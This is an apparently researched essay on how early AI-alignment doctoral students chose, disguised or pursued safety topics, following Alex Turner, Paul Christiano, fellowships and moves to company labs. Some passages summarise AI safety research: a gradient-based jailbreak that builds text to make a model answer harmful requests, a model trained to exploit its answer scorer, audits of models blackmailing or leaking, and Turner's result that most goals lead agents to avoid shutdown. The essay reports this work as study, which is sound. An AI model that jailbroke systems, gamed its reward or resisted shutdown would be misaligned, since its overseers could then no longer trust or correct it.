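The strongest argument for recasting is that it kept people in the field and gave them skills they used later. Wang and colleagues' 2026 audit depends on work by several of these people. Hendrycks helped create AgentHarm, one of its four safety tests, and Florian Tramèr helped create another. Sam Toyer co-wrote the jailbreak test that the audit used as an outside check, and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2023 paper that supplied its jailbreak templates. All four had started doctorates by 2018. Some students planned from the start to move to safety later. On AI Safety Support's 2021 panel, the doctoral student Lewis Hammond said he knew several people who were doing other AI research so that they could work on safety afterwards.

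Recasting also seems to have made safety easier to discuss. Critch credited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Russell's research agenda with making it normal to talk about the subject. By 2020, he guessed, at least 30% of the researchers he might meet at a leading conference would acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity, compared with almost none six years earlier. "Almost none" is probably too low, given how many respondents to the 2016 survey thought Russell had found an important problem. Critch warned that people were being polite to him, and that very few wanted to do anything about the risk. Some researchers were still cautious about their audience in the 2020s. Hendrycks later explained that he and his colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

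Robustness research produced methods that safety researchers still use. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers, repeatedly calculates which tiny changes to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error and makes them. Ren and colleagues treat a newer attack on language models as its direct counterpart. That attack uses similar calculations to choose, piece by piece, a string of text that makes a model answer a harmful request. By 2026 researchers routinely tested models against many kinds of jailbreaks.

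That helps with misuse, but less clearly with the original question of what a system will pursue by itself. After allowing for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that models which refused or failed harmful tasks on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between AgentHarm results and avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. The true difference could be much smaller, since the study covered 19 models, but a model that resists misuse will not necessarily behave well when nobody is attacking it.

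Interpretability has come closer to the original question. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included looking for meaningful patterns inside the network. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This is a direct test of whether people can discover a system's real aim. However, the successful teams could also search the training data, and their methods owe little to the statistical models in a thesis such as Victoria Krakovna's.

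Researchers have also continued to use a separate limit on damage. *SafeVLA* (2025) applied one to robots that see through cameras and follow spoken or written instructions, training them to complete tasks while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour low. As with the warehouse robot, people still had to define what was unsafe, so the method made robots more careful but did not help them learn what people want.

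Work on a recast topic could also lead back to a neglected one. Alex Turner worked on side effects with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, then finished a thesis in 2022, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

### Would students have chosen these topics anyway?

To show that recasting changed a student's topic, we would need to know what the student would have studied with a willing advisor. CHAI offers a rough comparison. Rachel Freedman said on the 2021 panel that its doctoral students had a lot of freedom to set their own agendas. She thought the most popular topics were probably related to reward modelling and learning from human feedback or interaction, though at least one person worked on interpretability and at least one on game theory. Their advisors were experts in learning from people, which limited the choice of topics. But the students did not need to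 disguise an interest in alignment, and many still seem to have chosen questions with clear models and experiments.

Researchers at company laboratories chose similar subjects even though they had no thesis committees. Between 2016 and 2018, those at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI worked on learning from human preferences, side effects and interpretability. Like Steinhardt, many of them believed experiments on existing systems were the best way to make progress. They had also trained in the same university departments and submitted papers to the same conferences, so reviewers' tastes could still have influenced them.

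MIRI's researchers didn't have to satisfy dissertation committees or develop products, and they concentrated on agent foundations. This might mean people choose different questions when they don't need academic approval. But MIRI also attracted people who already believed that experiments on current systems would miss the main problem. Early drafts of research proposals would be better evidence, because they could show whether students dropped questions about deception or power-seeking after talking to an advisor.

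## What could a student do when an advisor would not agree?

A student whose advisor would not supervise alignment work could look for another advisor, keep the subject out of the thesis, find outside funding or leave the university. The most detailed account of changing advisors is Alex Turner's, written in 2018, within months of the events, when he still remembered his doubts clearly. But he presented it as an example of careful planning and success, and a student who took the same risk and failed would have told it differently.

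### How Alex Turner changed advisors

In January 2018 Turner was a second-year doctoral student researching molecules. He had become interested in AI safety and assumed he would need years of study before he could contribute. Then he saw an advertisement for a summer internship at CHAI, Russell's center at Berkeley. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal, and Turner had not yet read any results in the field. He applied mainly to find out what he lacked.

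He opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked the problem that interested him most and, by his account, had an idea after about twenty minutes. He suspected somebody had already tried it or it was obviously flawed, so he wrote code and ran experiments to try to make it fail. The results supported the idea, which he called whitelist learning, and it became his proposal.

Turner also attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning and decision-making. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, asked him why he was working on molecules, given his plans. He put off the question for a week, then concluded that if he changed nothing, he would spend four more years on work he did not want to do.

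Turner's advisor disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced agents. Turner suspected that the advisor would be unlikely to support a change of research area, but his account does not record a refusal. He apparently told a reader afterwards that the advisor had argued against both the move and alignment research in general, but had not taken it personally and had respected his decision.

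Turner also worried about money, because he would be leaving a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer. If no other professor was receptive, he might have to abandon the doctorate or take on tens of thousands of dollars in loans. He also thought most graduate students who have this kind of disagreement with an advisor are mistaken and later regret it.

CHAI accepted him soon afterwards. Before acting, he asked for advice from CFAR staff, his university's confidential services, and safety researchers at universities and nonprofits. He also imagined that a year had passed and the switch had been a terrible mistake, and tried to work out why. By the time he wrote his account, he had a new advisor and was about to spend the summer working with Dylan Hadfield-Menell. He did not explain how he found the new advisor.

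The university was Oregon State. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner thanks Prasad Tadepalli for his advice and for trusting him to pursue his own directions "even before their sense was apparent". He also thanks Alan Fern, his first advisor, for support during a rocky first year. The 2018 account is about his second year and does not name the advisor who disagreed with him, so that advisor may not have been Fern.

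Turner also found outside funding for his work on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, while the National Science Foundation supported Tadepalli. The outside funding probably made it easier to accept an unusual student.

In 2019, shortly before his fourth year, Turner advised another aspiring researcher to choose a thesis committee wisely. He had picked his own professors because they were easy to get along with and seemed likely to be receptive to longer-term concerns. In 2022, the committee accepted his thesis, in which he estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. A committee in 2014 might have reacted differently.

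The thesis also gave the committee plenty to check. Its first part presents attainable utility preservation, Turner's method for limiting side effects. The method gives an agent extra goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for taking the short way across a room and 9 for the long way, but the short way smashes a shelf. The short way changes the robot's ability to pursue the extra goals by 0.6 on average, and the long way by 0.1. With a penalty of 5 points per unit, the short way is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the long way 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so the robot takes the long way without having been told that the shelf matters.

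The second part gives conditions under which most goals lead an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. In a simple case, shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on allows three others. If a goal assigns values to the four outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that the best one requires staying on. Tadepalli had agreed to supervise work on one of the questions that few students elsewhere managed to study.

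Turner needed a second professor in his own department who would agree. A student without one could try to transfer to another university. In 2016, Critch offered to find supportive advisors at Berkeley for students, including doctoral students transferring from other top schools, but they first had to be admitted to Berkeley.

An advisor who knew nothing about AI could be easier to deal with than one who had considered alignment and disagreed. A mathematics student about to spend the summer at MIRI replied to Turner's account that talking to advisors had been easier because they had no real opinion on whether AI safety mattered.

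### What the other choices required

An advisor could refuse to admit a student, fund alignment work, approve it as a thesis topic, or guide it. Each of the student's options avoided some of these refusals but not others.

| Choice | Admission | Money | Approval of the topic | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change advisors | Already settled, unless the student also changed university | Student had to find it again | New advisor and committee had to agree | Depended on the new advisor |
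| Work on alignment in spare time | Settled with an ordinary topic | Came with the ordinary topic | Not needed for the alignment work | Had to come from outside |
| Win a fellowship | Still needed | Settled for several years | Still needed | Still needed |
| Join a company lab | Not needed, but the company had to hire the student | Salary | Up to the employer | Came from colleagues, if they worked on alignment |

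### Keeping alignment out of the thesis

Paul Christiano is the best-known person who worked on alignment while earning a doctorate on something else. He belonged to Berkeley's theory of computing group, as the title of Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) indicates, and Umesh Vazirani chaired his committee. In *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017), he studied how a system can learn from its users when some of them lie.

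Christiano's example is an online marketplace that recommends merchants according to their reviews. A dishonest merchant can pay for good reviews, and the system cannot tell which reviewers are honest. He wanted the honest users to do nearly as well as if they had all followed the best single rule from the start. Regret is the amount by which they fall short of that.

If each user makes *k* decisions and a fraction α of users are manipulative, the manipulation adds regret per user of roughly

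√(*k*α)

Ignoring constant factors, if 1% of users are manipulative and there are 100 decisions per user, the total damage is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, or 0.01 per decision. With 10,000 decisions per user, the total is 10, or 0.001 per decision, so the damage per decision becomes negligible in the long run. If the system also knows who is friends with whom, the 1% is replaced by the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative, which is usually much smaller.

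The subject is close to alignment. Christiano pointed out that a system that recommends the dishonest merchant achieves its stated objective while doing something its designer did not intend, much like the boat that circled the lagoon. But the abstract does not mention advanced AI, and a committee could judge the theorems as ordinary learning theory.

Christiano did his explicit alignment work elsewhere. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists his Future of Life Institute award at $50,000 and describes a plan for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. People would examine only a system's most informative decisions. When they could no longer judge those alone, they would use a less capable AI system to help evaluate a more capable one, which would then help train the next. According to AXRP (2021), Christiano joined OpenAI to work on alignment after graduating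 in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

"Spare time" may understate this work, since $50,000 is most of the cost of a graduate student for a year. Christiano also had collaborators at MIRI and in company labs, so he did not depend on his department for criticism of his alignment ideas. A student without those contacts could have had as much free time but nobody to point out mistakes. It is also unclear whether Christiano wanted to write an alignment thesis. There is no known account of him proposing one to Vazirani or of Vazirani turning it down.

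Critch's *Deliberate Grad School* (2015) suggested that students choose mathematics, statistics, philosophy or theoretical computer science, because those programs tend to leave a lot of free time after students pass their exams. Biology and chemistry often require laboratory work that a clever student cannot speed up. Students who could not write a thesis on AI safety could choose a related, more popular topic to gain useful contacts, and study what they liked in their free time.

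Critch had used his spare time as a mathematics student to help found CFAR. He also recommended teaching undergraduates, because practice with calculus students, who are not especially interested in their teacher, had helped him explain unfamiliar arguments about AI safety. He reminded students that they did not have to stay in academia. He thought he might have done more valuable work during his doctorate if he had decided in advance against a typical postdoc. A student who decides this also depends less on the advisor's letter of recommendation.

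Some readers doubted that students had so much free time. One graduate student reported never having seen anyone in a rigorous program who had a lot of it and could pass the qualifying exams without a lot of study. Another reader added that lab work in computer science also took a lot of time, though it came in big blocks. Critch's experience in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide for a machine learning student with a grant-funded project and conference deadlines.

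By 2018 Critch was also warning students not to exaggerate the relevance of their work. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, he advised them to "leverage academia" by first learning whatever would help them understand safety, and not to worry about contributing to the field until they were ready. He feared that otherwise they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that ordinary AI research was "relevant to safety". Departments could then fill up with people who cared about safety but did nothing useful about it, which would falsely reassure everyone else.

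One reader objected that the line between ordinary and safety research is not so clear. For instance, making machine learning work with less data is a mainstream topic, but it could also help a system learn from a few examples what people want. Critch's test still seems useful for a student whose advisor insists on another subject. The student can do that work and admit that its purpose is training.

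Turner, more impatient, recommended working on alignment in one's free time, making proposals that showed original thinking, and then seeking funding to do it full-time. That suits a student who already has an idea, as Turner did. A student who has not yet learned how to do research would probably gain more from Critch's plan.

### Bringing one's own money

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy chose the first class of its fellowship for doctoral students in AI and machine learning. According to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, it selected seven fellows from more than 180 applicants and expected to spend about $1,245,000 on them over five years. It looked for applicants with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research.

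Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's later call for applications, each fellow received $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses, and payment of tuition and fees. The support lasted until the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, so a student selected at the end of the second year could expect three years of support, worth $150,000 excluding tuition and fees.

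The terms also gave students some independence from their advisors. A fellow could change topics within AI and machine learning, or take the money to a new research group or university. With such a fellowship, Turner could have left his first lab without risking debt. But a new group still had to accept the student, and its faculty might also lack expertise in alignment.

The fellowship also did little for people whom professors had already turned away. Applicants had to be doctoral students or expect to become doctoral students soon, and they could submit up to three letters of recommendation, which are easier to get with a supportive advisor. Six of the seven fellows in 2018 already had named advisors, and the seventh, Michael Janner, was about to start at Berkeley. Among the six, Aditi Raghunathan was working with Percy Liang at Stanford on provably reliable machine learning, and Noam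 Brown, at Carnegie Mellon, had built a program that beat top poker players. The fellows' biographies do not suggest that any of them needed the money to overcome an advisor's objections.

The number of applicants is only a rough measure of how many students wanted to write about alignment. Some of the 180 or more may have applied mainly for the stipend, and students who had given up on a doctorate could not apply. The odds did not improve much afterwards. Open Philanthropy chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants in 2019, and ten from more than 380 in 2020.

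### Leaving for a company lab

A student could also do without an advisor. Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning doctorate at Stanford and wanted a job as a research engineer at an organisation working on alignment. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed him together with Catherine Olsson. Olsson had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience, had worked at OpenAI, and was by then a research engineer at Google Brain.

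Ziegler spent about six weeks preparing for his job interview at OpenAI and was hired. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about his career, contrasted this with the six years his doctorate might have taken and reported that he thought many others could follow the same faster path.

Comparing six weeks with six years is a little misleading, because Ziegler had already been good enough to enter a doctoral program at Stanford. He needed six weeks to prepare for one interview, and a student whom every strong department had rejected might have needed much longer. The interview's summary also does not mention an advisor's attitude as a reason that either Ziegler or Olsson left, so their cases show how to avoid needing an advisor rather than what happened after a refusal.

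Some people managed with even fewer qualifications, such as Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and had no university degree. He studied machine learning independently and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. But *AI safety researcher career review* describes a doctorate as the usual first step and a likely requirement for research roles at DeepMind and academic centers. A student who left early could therefore find engineering work at one lab but be unable to apply for research posts at another.

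Around the end of the decade, people without a doctorate could also get help to retrain. *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* describes a program in which MIRI paid people to study machine learning for three months. That is long enough to learn standard methods, but it does not replace a doctorate's years of supervised research.

A student could take a company job and work under a manager, without needing an advisor or a thesis committee. But the company decided which projects to fund and could reverse those decisions. An engineer hired to work on alignment would have had knowledgeable colleagues every day, while one hired for other work might still have had to study alignment in the evenings. The student also gave up the PhD that most professorships required. If many of the students most interested in alignment left, universities would have had fewer people who could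 later supervise others.

Some people later argued that this was no great loss. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, written by someone with experience of AI safety research in a German doctoral program, argues that researchers can spend months or a year on a paper that has no effect outside academia. Its author calls these "somewhat hot takes" and is less confident that they apply in other countries. A student in 2018 could at least have argued that a doctorate kept both academic and company jobs open.

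### Accounts by people who gave up

Nearly everyone in these accounts succeeded. Turner found a second advisor, Christiano finished his thesis and went to OpenAI, and Ziegler got the job he wanted. But suppose ten students had taken the same risk as Turner, and seven had lost their funding and left. The three who stayed would have had papers, interviews and a reason to give advice, while the other seven might never have mentioned it in public. The accounts therefore show that each route was possible, but provide almost no evidence of how likely it was to work.

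Detailed first-person accounts by students who gave up on an alignment doctorate before 2019 are hard to find, and the closest evidence is secondhand. In *Announcing AASAA* (2017), the founder of a volunteer project to teach AI safety described meeting many intelligent, motivated people who were willing to switch to research but "unable to get there". They had to learn from difficult papers, usually with no one to answer their questions, and could not be sure of a salary at the end. The founder thought that only people with a high tolerance for risk or a perfect safety net could commit fully.

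The founder was recruiting volunteers for an online course, and so had reason to stress how hard the existing path was. The announcement also does not say how many of these people had approached a professor. One person who replied had the impression, from a single conversation, that doctoral places were very competitive. Another asked for a list of topics suitable for a bachelor's or master's thesis, because outsiders could not easily tell which published problems were tractable. These people were stuck at an earlier stage than Turner, since they had neither an advisor nor a proposal.

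The person Turner advised in 2019 was in a similar position. He was doing an honours project on computer vision in Australia. He had children to support, and a doctoral stipend there would have paid about a quarter of his salary. He hoped to persuade his employer to pay for a doctorate. If that failed, he planned to do research part-time for about five years, until his children had grown up.
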